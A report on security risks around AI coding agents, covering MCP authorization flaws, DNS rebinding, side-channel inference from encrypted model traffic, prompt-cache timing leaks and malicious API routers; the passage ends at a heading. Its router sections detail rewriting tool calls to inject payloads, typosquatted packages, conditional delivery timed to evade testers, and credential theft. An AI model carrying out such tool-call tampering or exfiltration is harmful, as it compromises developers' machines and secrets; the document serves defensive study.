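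MCP clients must use PKCE, an extension of OAuth that limits the damage from a stolen authorization code. The client generates a secret for each login and at first sends only a value derived from it. It must later present the secret itself to exchange the code for a token, so a thief who has only the code can't get a token. The protection fails if the authorization server also accepts logins without PKCE, so MCP forbids clients to proceed unless the server advertises support for it.

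PKCE does not prevent mix-up attacks, in which the attacker runs one of the authorization servers that a client uses and tricks the client into sending it a code from an honest server. The client sends its PKCE secret along with the code. The new specification requires clients to record which server they expect a response from and compare it with the server named in the response. It recommends but does not yet require that authorization servers include this name, so a client may have nothing to compare. The maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a later revision.

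Many tool servers need access to someone else's service. In the measurement study, 81 of the 119 servers connected to an outside platform on the user's behalf. Suppose the developer's coding agent uses a tool server that works with an issue tracker. In the simplest design, the tool server takes whatever token the agent sends and forwards it to the issue tracker. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls this token passthrough and forbids it. A tool server that doesn't check which service a token is for may accept one that the user granted to a different service. The issue tracker also can't use the token to distinguish the tool server's requests from a thief's. The agent should instead use one token with the tool server, and the tool server should use a separate one with the issue tracker.

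Separate tokens still leave room for an attack known as the confused deputy, in which a program with legitimate access uses it for the wrong person. It works as follows when the tool server has a single fixed identity at the issue tracker:

1. The developer approves the tool server's access, and the issue tracker stores a cookie in the browser to remember the approval.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the tool server and sends the developer a link that starts a login for it.
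3. The issue tracker recognizes the tool server and the cookie, and skips the approval page.
4. The tool server sends the resulting authorization code to the attacker's client, which exchanges it for access to the developer's account.

Every server in this sequence is honest, and the attack works even if every connection is encrypted. To prevent it, the tool server itself has to ask the user to approve each new client before contacting the issue tracker.

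### Web pages that reach local servers

DNS rebinding lets an attacker use a developer's browser to reach an HTTP tool server on the developer's computer. Developers often run servers this way and assume that nobody outside can reach them. Browsers normally prevent a script on one website from reading data from another, and they tell sites apart by name. The developer visits the attacker's site, which loads a script. The attacker then changes the site's DNS record so that its name points to the developer's computer. The script's next request to that name goes to the local tool server, and the browser allows it because the name hasn't changed.

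Restricting the server to local connections does not stop this, because the request comes from a browser on the same computer. The Origin check works because the browser attaches the name of the attacker's site to the request, so the server can refuse it. A server that requires a token is also safe as long as the script doesn't have one, and a stdio server has no network address for the browser to contact.

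In December 2025 the maintainers of MCP's official TypeScript library disclosed that its protection against DNS rebinding was off by default (CVE-2025-66414). This could expose developers who used the library to run a local HTTP server without authentication. The specification already required the Origin check at the time, but that requirement alone had not prevented the vulnerability.

### From session identifiers to state handles

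HTTP does not by itself link one request to the next. Until the July 2026 revision of MCP, a server could link a client's requests by giving the client a session identifier to send with each one. If the server also treated the identifier as proof of who was calling, anyone who stole or guessed it could join the session.

The C++ library oatpp-mcp made it practical to guess session identifiers (CVE-2025-6515) because it used the memory address of a session's data as the identifier, and computers reuse memory addresses. An attacker could open and close many sessions, note the identifiers, and wait for the server to assign one of them to another user. The attacker could then send requests in that session, and the server would deliver the answers to the victim's client. This let the attacker put text into the victim's agent without tampering with the victim's connection.

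The new revision removed sessions from the protocol, mainly so that any copy of a server can answer any request. A server that needs to remember something, such as the contents of a shopping cart, now issues a handle, which the agent passes back as an ordinary tool argument. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), an advantage of this design is that the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to the next.

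A handle is exposed to more parties than a session identifier, which travelled in a header between the client and the tool server. Because the handle becomes part of the conversation, the host also sends it to the provider, through any router on the way, and it may end up in saved transcripts. This is harmless if the tool server follows the official guidance never to treat possession of a handle as authentication. Servers should also make handles unpredictable and store each one with its owner's identity, taken from the verified token. A server without authentication has no verified identity to store, so it relies on nobody else learning the handle. Servers and clients that support older versions may still use session identifiers, so the older attack remains possible.

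### Connection settings that run code

To add a stdio server, the user gives the host a startup command, which the host runs with the user's permissions. Some hosts let users install a server with one click, and an attacker can publish a configuration whose command runs malicious code before or instead of starting a server. Model Context Protocol requires such hosts to show the full command, warn that it will run code, and wait for explicit approval. A user who doesn't read shell commands easily may still approve a malicious one, so the guidance also recommends running the server in a sandbox.

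Through a flaw in mcp-remote, a hostile remote server could run commands on the user's computer, even though the user supplied only an address. mcp-remote connects hosts that can only use stdio to remote servers. The host starts it locally, and it connects to the server over HTTP. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes the flaw (CVE-2025-6514), which JFrog rated 9.6 out of 10 for severity.

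The attack took place during login, when the remote server tells the client where to find the login page. mcp-remote asked the operating system to open that address in a browser without checking that it was an ordinary web address. On Windows, the address passed through a command shell, so a malicious server could hide a command in it and choose the command's arguments. On macOS and Linux, JFrog could start existing programs but had only limited control over their arguments. Versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 were vulnerable, and version 0.1.16 fixed the flaw.

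JFrog describes a second route, in which the user connects to a legitimate server over plain HTTP and an attacker on the same local network hijacks the connection. JFrog considers this likely inside companies, where people tend to trust servers on their own network and omit encryption. Without TLS, an attacker can normally read and alter tool traffic, but the flaw in mcp-remote also let the attacker take control of the developer's machine. On 9 July 2025, the day the flaw was disclosed, an assessment in the public CVE record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), listed no known exploitation.

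The official guidance now covers this type of flaw. Clients must accept only web addresses for the login page and must not use a command shell to open them. They may accept unencrypted addresses only on the user's own machine during development.

A hostile server can also supply addresses that the client fetches in the background during login. If an address is inside a company's network, the server can use the client to send requests to systems that outsiders can't reach. This attack is called server-side request forgery. It matters most for hosts that run in a data centre, where a request to an internal address may return cloud credentials. Tool servers have the same problem when someone gives them an address to fetch. An Internet-Draft by Mohiuddin collects public reports about two such servers, one that fetches web pages and one that controls a browser.

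The obvious defence is to block internal addresses, but DNS rebinding can defeat a careless implementation. The attacker's domain resolves to a harmless address during the check, then to an internal one when the program makes the request. The program has to connect to the same address it checked, and check again after every redirect.

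## What can be learned from traffic that stays encrypted

An attacker who only watches encrypted traffic may still learn what a conversation is about, though they can't edit a tool call or copy an API key. A Wi-Fi operator, an internet service provider, or a government with access to the provider's lines can record the size, direction and time of every packet. They don't need a false certificate to do this, and neither end of the connection will notice.

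### How streaming exposes the length of each token

A model generates its response one token at a time, and a token is usually a word or part of one. Because a long response can take many seconds, most services stream it, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready. Each piece travels in its own encrypted message. The ciphers that TLS normally uses add a fixed amount to whatever they encrypt:

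size of encrypted message = size of original message + constant

When a model's reply is streamed token by token, a longer token makes a longer encrypted message, so an observer can infer a token's length without being able to read it, even if the encryption is sound. The observer can also tell from the gaps between messages how quickly the model produced each token.

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, from March 2024, shows how packet sizes reveal token lengths in a recording of a model answering a question about Portugal. The first packet was 95 bytes and carried the token "Port". The second was 93 bytes and carried "ug". Both packets contained the same 91 bytes of wrapping, so an observer who subtracts 91 gets token lengths of four and two. Anyone can find the size of the wrapping by sending a request to the same service and looking at the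 reply. Some services resend the whole response so far with each new token. For those, the observer subtracts the size of the previous packet instead.

Token lengths rule out most words but leave many possibilities. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn et al., 2024) gives the example "She has a ___ and a ___", where the missing nouns have four and five letters. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, which makes at least 796,400 grammatical sentences. Context narrows these down. If the previous sentence was about pets, "bird" and "puppy" are far more likely than "debt" and "piano". Punctuation helps too. A word's token usually includes the space before it, so a one-character token is almost certainly a punctuation mark and may show where a sentence ends.

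### Reconstructing responses from token lengths

Weiss and colleagues treated the problem as translation from token lengths to English. They trained one language model to translate the start of a response and another to translate the rest passage by passage, using its guess at each passage as context for the next. The researchers trained both on GPT-4's answers to general questions in a public dataset and tested them on 10,000 other answers. They assumed an attacker who watches packets on the user's local network or along the route to the provider.

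The published paper reports that the attack accurately reconstructed 27% of responses and inferred the topic of 53%. Weiss and colleagues' more detailed preprint gives 29% and 55%, and shows that these figures cover only the opening segment, roughly the first sentence, which is easier to guess because assistants often begin with stock phrases. Over whole responses, the attack inferred the topic in 38% of cases and reconstructed the text very accurately in 5.5%. The standard for inferring a topic was also lenient. One reconstruction counted as a success even though it replaced "mental focus and productivity" with "weight loss and inflammation".

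The attack did worse against the provider's API, which is what an agent host connects to. OpenAI's API sent tokens in pairs at the time, and the attack inferred the topic of 17.7% of opening segments, compared with 38% for ChatGPT in the browser under the best conditions. The attack also depended on having examples of the model's writing. When the researchers trained on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's answers, success fell to about 5%. Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy varied greatly with other prompts and models. It also pointed out that the attacker can't check which reconstructions are right.

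### Recognizing one topic

A surveillance agency may not need to read messages if it can identify the people who ask about a particular subject. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this is possible with 28 commercially available models. They used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, and sent each version 100 times to each model, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted response messages, and tested them on 20 versions of the question held out of training.

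Each classifier's score is its precision averaged over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, and recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%, and packet sizes alone were usually enough. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's Nova models.

These scores come from test data in which the topic was common. McDonald and Bar Or also projected the results to a setting with 10,000 other conversations for every one on the topic. For 17 models they report 100% precision at 20% recall, meaning that the attacker would find a fifth of the relevant conversations without a single false alarm. The strength of that claim depends on how rare false alarms really are:

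precision = *r* / (*r* + *N* × *f*)

Here *r* is recall, *N* is the number of other conversations for each one on the topic, and *f* is the share of those other conversations that the classifier wrongly flags. Suppose an internet provider records 100 conversations about money laundering and 1,000,000 about other things. At 20% recall it finds 20 of the 100, and the rest depends on *f*:

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
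|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 1 in 2,343 | 20 | 427 | 4.5% |
| 3 in 2,343 | 20 | 1,280 | 1.5% |

For four models, McDonald and Bar Or report a precision of 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what the formula gives for one false alarm in 2,343. That seems to be the size of the test, since it is a fifth of the 11,716 Quora questions. A precision of 100% would then mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in the test. But a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 3 in 2,343 would still raise none about one time in 20, so the experiment can't reliably distinguish the first row of the table from the last. Showing even 50% precision at this recall would take about 150,000 unrelated conversations without a false alarm.

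Real traffic may also be harder to sort. It includes questions about tax fraud and banking rules, whose answers could resemble answers about money laundering more than the answers to most Quora questions do. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes its precision figures as projections limited by the amount and variety of the data.

The attack can do harm even when its precision is low. In the table's last row, the classifier reduces a million conversations to 1,300, and a government might be willing to investigate everyone who had one of them. An attacker who sees several conversations from the same person can also combine the evidence. In a larger experiment on one model, the classifiers kept improving as McDonald and Bar Or gave them more data.

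### What agent traffic adds

Agents may be easier to recognize than chats because one task produces many requests and responses, with pauses while tools run. A host such as Codex resends the whole history with each request, so the increase in request size shows roughly how much each step added. If a request is much larger than the one before it, for example, the agent may have just read a long file.

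*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that the varied outputs of agents produce recognizable bursts in the traffic between users and agents. Its method, AgentPrint, identified the agent behind a traffic recording with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.866, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). The attack requires a network link between the user and the agent. A coding agent that runs on the developer's computer has no such link, so an observer would have to use the agent's traffic with the provider.

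*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tests what an observer can learn from encrypted traffic between agents and models. Teams of two to five agents worked on tasks in ten categories, including coding, bug fixing, contract analysis and clinical reasoning. The observer used a classifier that saw only the times, sizes and directions of packets, and had to identify which of the ten categories each task belonged to. The test tasks were not in its training data. The classifier was right about 85% of the time when it saw every agent's traffic, and between 66.5% and 78% when it saw one agent's, depending on how the team was organized. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The most informative single feature was the amount of data that agents sent to the model in a burst.

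The same researchers could also correctly identify which model had produced a response in more than 95% of cases with ten models and 92% with 20. Knowing the model could help an attacker choose the right classifier for a further attack.

The conditions favoured the observer. All the agents used one small model on the researchers' own server, the recordings contained no ordinary internet delays, and every task belonged to one of the classifier's ten categories. Accuracy fell from 83% to 52% when the researchers trained the classifier on teams that communicated through a central planner and tested it on teams whose members talked directly, or the reverse. An attacker who doesn't know how the victim's agents work together should expect poorer results.

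Companies might want to use the same methods to find agents that employees run without permission. *Detecting Shadow AI* lists the practical obstacles. A company needs a recording point on the network path and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and the result is only probable and doesn't identify the program or user responsible. Attackers also face most of these obstacles.

### Padding, batching and random filler

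Providers can make responses harder to recognize by changing what they send. The table lists defences tested or discussed by McDonald and Bar Or and by Weiss and colleagues.

| Defence | What it hides | What stays visible | Cost | Use by providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Padding:** random-length text in each message | The length of each token | Timing and the number of messages | Extra bandwidth | Cloudflare, OpenAI, Microsoft Azure, Mistral |
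| **Batching:** several tokens per message | Individual lengths and gaps | The size and timing of each batch | Text appears in larger steps | Google, Anthropic, Alibaba |
| **Random filler:** fake messages among the real ones | Which messages carry tokens | Some of the overall pattern | Two to three times the traffic | None reported |
| **No streaming:** the whole response at once | All detail about single tokens | Total length and waiting time | The user waits for the full response | An option the user can choose |

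Cloudflare introduced padding in March 2024, after Weiss and colleagues reported their attack. After the Whisper Leak disclosure, OpenAI and xAI deployed protections in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined to make changes or didn't reply. Providers that batch tokens probably do so for efficiency, and batching didn't always protect them. Alibaba sent an average of 4.4 tokens per message, but the best classifiers still scored about 99% on its models.

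In McDonald and Bar Or's tests on GPT-4o mini, where the defences worked less well than on most models, padding reduced the classifier's summary score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in batches of five reduced it from 98.2% to 94.8%, and adding random filler reduced it from 98.1% to 93.3%. Microsoft considers that padding on Azure leaves no practical risk, even though these reductions look small. The base-rate formula helps to explain why. When non-target conversations outnumber targets by 10,000 to 1, a few more false alarms sharply reduce precision. One unpadded model with a summary score of 93.4% had a projected precision of only 1.5% at 20% recall.

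*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is less reassuring. It examines seven common ways of deploying LLM applications and judges only one to be fully defended. The attacker uses the same application as the victim to collect example conversations and the traffic they produce. A language model then repeatedly refines a guess at the victim's question, looking for text that fits the victim's traffic and resembles the closest examples. On medical and legal applications, the attack recovered an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation. These applications cover a narrow range of subjects, which makes guessing easier than it would be for a general assistant.

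Accounts differ on whether OpenAI pads the API responses that agent hosts receive. Zhang and colleagues found padding only in the web chat, whereas McDonald and Bar Or cite a change to OpenAI's library for API developers as evidence of padding. A developer can check whether a particular host receives padded responses by looking in the decrypted responses for the extra field, which OpenAI calls "obfuscation".

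Padding responses does not hide the size of requests, and outgoing data was the best clue to an agent's task in Pouryousef and colleagues' experiment. Hiding sizes in both directions would help only partly. When the researchers removed every size-based feature, the classifier still identified the task in 54% to 59% of cases from timing and the order of events. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) makes the general point that a defence aimed only at packet size leaves timing and direction unchanged.

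A provider could hide nearly everything by sending packets of equal size at a constant rate, even when the model is producing no output. According to *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026), such schemes more than double the bandwidth, and no system that prioritizes efficiency can eliminate the leak entirely. Attested hardware doesn't remove the leak, because an observer outside the machine can still measure the packets.

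Microsoft suggests that users turn off streaming, choose providers with protections, and use a VPN, which sends all traffic through an encrypted tunnel to another company's server. A VPN makes it harder for the local network to sort the traffic, but the VPN company can still observe the connection to the provider. Cloudflare's gateway adds padding to responses from any provider to protect them from observers, but it has to decrypt the responses to do so, which lets one more company read the conversation.

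### Timing leaks from shared prompt caches

Another customer of the same provider can learn about a user's prompts without seeing any of the user's traffic. A model has to process the whole prompt before it responds, and many providers cache the results. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the provider reuses the cached results and the first token arrives sooner. When customers share a cache, an attacker can send a guessed prompt and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

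*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. The researchers sent long prompts of random letters from one account, sent prompts with the same beginning from another, and compared the second account's response times with those for entirely new prompts. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared the cache between unrelated customers. At OpenAI, one of the seven, the sharing affected a model that converts text into numerical vectors but not the chat model they tested. At least five providers made changes after the researchers reported their findings.

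The researchers couldn't extract unknown prompts in practice. An attacker would have to guess the text token by token, and a single mistake ruins every later guess. Repeating a measurement is also difficult because the attacker's own guess enters the cache. The attack is more plausible when the attacker already knows most of the prompt. Every user of an agent host may send the same standing instructions and tool list, so an attacker with a copy would need to guess only what comes next, such as a developer's saved instructions. Even then, a short correct guess changes the timing very little.

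Later work took the threat more seriously. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) cites three attacks with success rates of up to 100% against unprotected installations of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models. In its own measurements, the first token took 22% as long to arrive for a cached prompt as for an uncached one.

A separate cache for each user stops other customers from exploiting these differences, but the provider then has to process common text, such as a host's standing instructions, again for every user. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes sharing the common opening and separating customers from the point where their prompts diverge. It estimates from simulations that this would keep 93% of the cache's benefit. Another approach is to delay cached responses until they look uncached. In a test of *Mirage* (2026) on a small model, delaying every cached response made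 the wait 476 milliseconds. Delaying only some, which is the default setting, cut the wait to 44 milliseconds and kept the attacker's success at about the level of guessing.

### When a tool server infers the user's aim

A tool server has much better information than a network observer because it receives the agent's tool calls in readable form. *IntentMiner* (Yao, Wang et al., 2025) studies an honest-but-curious tool server, which does what the agent asks but tries to work out why. The server has its own tool descriptions and the arguments and results of each call, but not the user's question.

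In one example, an agent calls a tool to find heart-healthy foods and lists high blood pressure, borderline high cholesterol and prediabetes in the arguments. It then requests a diet plan and includes the user's age, weight and height. The server correctly infers that the user wants to manage these conditions through diet, but it doesn't have to infer the conditions because the agent states them.

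IntentMiner uses a language model to analyze each call in three steps. It infers a general purpose from the tool's name and description, adds details from the arguments, and checks the result against what the tool returned. It then combines its conclusions about all the calls to infer the user's aim. The researchers tested it on ToolACE, a set of simulated conversations between users and agents, of which 1,043 involved tool calls. Other language models judged that the inferred aim matched the user's question in 73% to 86% of cases, depending on which model inferred it. Leaving out any of the three steps lowered the score by 14 to 22 percentage points.

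Many of these inferences were easy. For example, one user asked for a list of upcoming Azure events, and the server's inference was nearly identical to the request. ToolACE also contains few sensitive requests, and only 204 of its 11,300 conversations include the word "health". The experiment gave the attacker all the calls in a task, whereas a real agent may split them among servers run by different companies. The results therefore show that tool calls usually reveal the request behind them, but they are weaker evidence of how often a server could learn something the agent hadn't already told it.

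Padding would not help here, because the tool server is the intended recipient. Even when the secure-channel assumption fully holds, the user's aim reaches a company the user may know nothing about. Yao, Wang and colleagues suggest three defences. Homomorphic encryption would let a server compute on data it can't read, but each tool would have to support it. A trusted relay could hide who is asking, but tool-call arguments such as age and medical history might still identify the person, and the relay would see them too. The agent could also send decoy requests, but this would require extra tool calls.

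A host can reduce the problem more simply by sending less information. The agent in the example could have asked for recipes low in salt and sugar without naming a diagnosis. This doesn't work against a router, which receives the user's original question.

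## Routers that read and rewrite traffic, and how common abuse is

A router can read and change the conversations that pass through it, whereas a network observer has to guess at their contents from packet sizes. Developers give routers this access voluntarily, usually to save money or to use a model they couldn't otherwise reach.

### Why people use routers

Developers use routers partly for convenience. OpenRouter offers more than 400 models from over 60 providers through one endpoint, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, so a developer can try a new model without opening another account or changing the agent.

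Others use routers because the provider won't serve them. Anthropic does not offer its models in mainland China, and opening an account requires a foreign phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address (Qian, 2026, *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*). Since September 2025 Anthropic has also refused to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, and since April 2026 it has asked some users for a photo ID and a live selfie. Many Chinese developers get around these restrictions by using a "transfer station", an overseas relay that forwards their requests and takes payment through WeChat or Alipay.

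Transfer stations also undercut the provider's official price, usually by 70–90% according to Qian. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, found a package of $3,333 in Anthropic credit on sale for 425 yuan, or about $60.

Operators can charge so little because they pool accounts that cost them little or nothing. They register accounts in bulk to collect free credits, or divide one flat-rate subscription among many customers. Some use stolen cards, or reverse a card payment after they have spent the credit. Chinese developers have also said that some operators make their real profit by selling customers' conversations as training data, but Qian could not verify whether operators do this systematically.

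Merchants sell accounts and payment cards to pool operators, who combine dozens or hundreds of accounts behind a single interface and switch to others when a provider flags one. Relays then sell access to the pool. Since the provider account belongs to the pool, the developer has no provider log to compare with what the relay delivered. The provider sees only the relay, so it can't warn the developer if it notices something wrong.

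Pooling also undermines protections that providers build around accounts. A provider can keep a separate prompt cache for each account, so that one customer can't detect another's prompts by timing the replies. This doesn't help when many customers of a relay share an account. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-source gateways connected to OpenAI and Anthropic. By default, none used a separate provider credential for each customer, and with a shared credential all five let one customer observe the state of another's cache. On one live commercial route, a controlled test recovered eight consecutive positions of a target text.

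### How many routers there are

Nobody has a full count of router use. LiteLLM, the most popular open-source router, has more than 240 million downloads on Docker Hub, a site that distributes packaged software. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

Internet scans give a better idea of the grey market. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days and later counted more than 80,000. The first 10,867 were spread over 457 networks, and nearly all ran sub2api or its predecessor, Claude Relay Service. Lenhard, however, reports that almost every relay he looked at ran one-api or new-api. The two samples hardly overlap in software, so neither can cover the whole market.

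Team Cymru also measured traffic at 304 relays hosted in the United States. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes to them and downloaded more than 7. Seventeen relays sent data directly to Anthropic's API, and they uploaded 58 times as much as they downloaded. Markovic notes that this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, perhaps by a company that wants to train its own model on the answers. But coding agents could produce the same pattern, since a host that resends the whole conversation history with each request uploads far more than it downloads.

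### Why a router needs no break-in

The developer has configured the host to send its requests to the router, so the router decrypts each one without having to break into anything. It then sends the request to the provider over a second connection.

Xie and colleagues describe what the router does between the two connections. It checks the customer's key, picks one of its own accounts at the provider, attaches that account's credential, forwards the request, streams the response back, and records how many tokens to charge for. It needs only a few fields for this, such as the model name, but it can also read the source code, command output and any passwords in the same message.

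A request may pass through more than one router. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed account of the study by Liu and colleagues, repeats their example of a developer who buys access from a reseller on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. The reseller gets its keys from a larger aggregator. The aggregator sends requests through OpenRouter, which passes them to the company that runs the model. All four can read everything, but the developer chose only the reseller and has no way to see the others.

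Luo and colleagues call the resulting weakness the response-path integrity gap. The host has no way to verify that a tool call came from the model, so it will also execute one that a router wrote. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues tested four agent frameworks, including Claude Code and Codex, and none checked whether a response had been changed in transit.

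Luo and colleagues trace the gap to users unintentionally giving routers permission to rewrite their traffic. A developer who sets up a router agrees to let it read the traffic, because it couldn't route the traffic otherwise. But a router that can read a tool call can also rewrite it undetected, because nothing checks for changes. The gap remains even if every router on the path is honest, since the developer still has to trust the operator that the tool call is the model's. Choosing a reputable operator makes harm less likely, and a company that runs its own gateway may reasonably decide that this is enough.

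### Four ways to abuse the position

Liu and colleagues describe two basic attacks, payload injection and secret exfiltration, and two variants of payload injection that are harder to detect. All four would work in the build-fixing example, where the model has returned a command to install the lodash package.

In payload injection, the router rewrites the tool call after the provider sends it. It keeps the tool's name and the required format, so the host receives what looks like an ordinary shell command. For instance, the router could replace the installation command with one that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server, and leave the model's sentence about a missing library unchanged. A host that allows downloads only from a list of known domains would block this version of the attack.

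Dependency-targeted injection gets around such a list. The attacker publishes a malicious package in the public registry that the developer normally uses, under a name easily mistaken for that of a real package. The router then replaces the real package's name in the command with the malicious one's, and the host downloads the malicious package from the usual registry. A copy can remain in the computer's package cache, where later sessions may pick it up even if the developer has stopped using the router.

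With conditional delivery, the router attacks only when some condition holds. Liu and colleagues list five kinds of condition: the tool that the model calls, words in the conversation, signs of who the user is or how the agent is set up, the time, and the number of requests so far. A router could leave a developer's first few builds unchanged and change a package only after the developer has turned off approval prompts, so a short trial of the router would not reveal the attack.

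In secret exfiltration, the router copies sensitive data without changing the messages. Suppose the failing build prints a database password in its error log. The host sends the log to the model as the result of the command, and the router copies the password. It can also copy source code and the developer's saved instructions. The build then works as it should, and the developer's machine shows no sign of the theft.

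### What 428 routers did

In a study published in April 2026, Liu and colleagues looked for these attacks in publicly available routers. They bought access to 28 routers through Taobao, Xianyu (a Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods) and storefronts hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

They put every router through the same procedure, which *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* sets out in detail:

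1. They registered an account and connected a coding agent to the router from inside a sandbox.
2. They gave the agent a random selection of tasks, some of their own and some from TerminalBench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. The tasks naturally led to shell commands, package installations and file changes.
3. They executed every tool call that came back, and recorded network connections, changed files and unusual processes.
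4. A separate AI agent reviewed the suspicious cases and sorted them into harmless rewriting, possible attacks and confirmed attacks.

As bait, the researchers also let each router see working Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials that they owned and monitored, and the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet with a little money in it.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
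| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection behind a condition | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

A router counted in the first row only if it had turned a tool call into a command or package that the attacker controlled, so clumsy reformatting did not qualify. For the third row, someone had to use the credential at Amazon after it had passed through the router. The wallet held less than $50.

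One of the two routers that hid their attacks waited for 50 requests before it changed anything. The other acted only if the agent seemed to be running without approval prompts and the project's programming language was Rust or Go. Whoever set these conditions had evidently considered how a cautious customer or a researcher would test the service, and which victims were worth the risk.

The table covers only 28 paid routers, too few to show whether they are safer with credentials than free ones. If paid routers misused AWS credentials as often as the free ones did, a sample of 28 would still contain no case about 30% of the time. The comparison for injected code is just as weak. One of the 28 paid routers (3.6%) and eight of the 400 free ones (2%) injected code, but the paid figure is compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 18%.

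The table also doesn't show who was responsible. If a free router forwards requests to another router, the second one may have changed the tool call or copied the credential, perhaps without the first operator's knowledge. The result for the developer is the same, but the counts are better evidence about paths to a model than about the people who run the first router on each path.

### Leaked keys and decoy relays

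Two further experiments by Liu and colleagues show how easily an outsider can get into such a path. In the first, they leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where router operators gather. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, including in more than seven Codex sessions. In at least one session, the researchers could see several other credentials. They couldn't always tell whether a router operator had added the key to a pool or someone unconnected with routers had used it directly.

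The second experiment used decoy relays with deliberately poor security: a vulnerable version of Claude Relay Service on 20 domains, and two other relay programs with weak passwords on 20 internet addresses. The decoys drew more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts from 147 addresses. Much of this was probably the routine scanning that any exposed server attracts, but other people's routers later began sending real customers' requests through the decoys.

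The decoys handled about 2 billion billed tokens and roughly 13 gigabytes of readable prompts and responses. This traffic included 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, and 99 credentials. The researchers kept only summary data and scrambled fingerprints of the traffic. An attacker in their position could have inserted a command into any of the 440 sessions. In 401 of them (91%), the agent was running in "YOLO mode", in which the host executes tool calls without asking, so the attacker would not have needed to disguise the command cleverly.

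The developers in those sessions had presumably picked a router that worked well enough, and its operator may have meant no harm. But someone on the path had saved money by using a stranger's relay. So a router's record of good behaviour can't rule out a hostile party behind it, and traffic that took a safe path when the developer tested it may take a different one a week later.

The share of sessions in YOLO mode may not be typical, because it comes from people whose traffic ended up on insecure relays. Developers who buy from more careful services may also be more careful with approval prompts. Still, the share suggests that the router that attacked only such sessions could easily have found them.

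### From 428 routers to the wider market

Liu and colleagues sampled commodity routers, mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Their definition of a router also includes cloud services such as Amazon Bedrock and the gateways that companies run for their own staff, but they did not test enterprise or invite-only services. An employer has little reason to plant malware on its own developers' machines, so the figure of nine in 428 doesn't apply to company gateways. However, an outsider can break into the gateway software, as happened with LiteLLM in March 2026.

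Multiplying the study's 2% by Team Cymru's 80,000 relays would not give a reliable count of malicious relays, even for the grey market, because neither group drew a random sample and each found its routers by a different method. The study also counts each router once, whether it serves three hobbyists or several thousand developers, so the share of agent sessions that pass through a malicious router could be much higher or lower than 2%.

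The counts for the 428 routers are minimums. The researchers could find a conditional attack only if their tests happened to meet its condition. They met at least two such conditions, but a router that attacks only after 5,000 requests, or only when it sees a particular company's name, would have passed the tests. The bait credentials expose only thieves who use them, so they miss anyone who recognizes the trap or saves the credentials for later. They also can't detect an operator who only stores conversations, which may be the most common abuse if the rumours Qian reports are true.

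In November 2026 Wu and colleagues reported a later study of 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They screened 3,332 responses to requests about code and software set-up, and could not confirm a malicious addition in any of them. In the first round of tests, four relays returned tool calls although the request had switched tools off. None did so when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. Mistakes in converting between API formats could produce such tool calls without any bad intent.

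The two studies don't contradict each other. If 2% of relays injected code, a random sample of 20 would contain no offender about two times in three. The samples also came from different places. Wu and colleagues required an English interface and payment by credit card or PayPal, and most of their relays differed from the resellers on Taobao. The team sent single, harmless questions without planted credentials or a running agent, so an attack that waits for an unattended coding session would not have started. Wu and colleagues warn against pooling their rates with those from the earlier study.

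## How agents behave when a response has been rewritten, and what the host can check

A rewritten tool call does harm only if the host runs it. In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Liu and colleagues used their own router to rewrite tool calls on their way to Claude Code, Codex and two other hosts. Every call with an injected command arrived in a form the host could read, as did 99.6% of the calls with a swapped package name. The test did not check whether the hosts ran these calls, so approval prompts or a sandbox might still have stopped some of them.

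### Four coding agents and 400 injected tool calls

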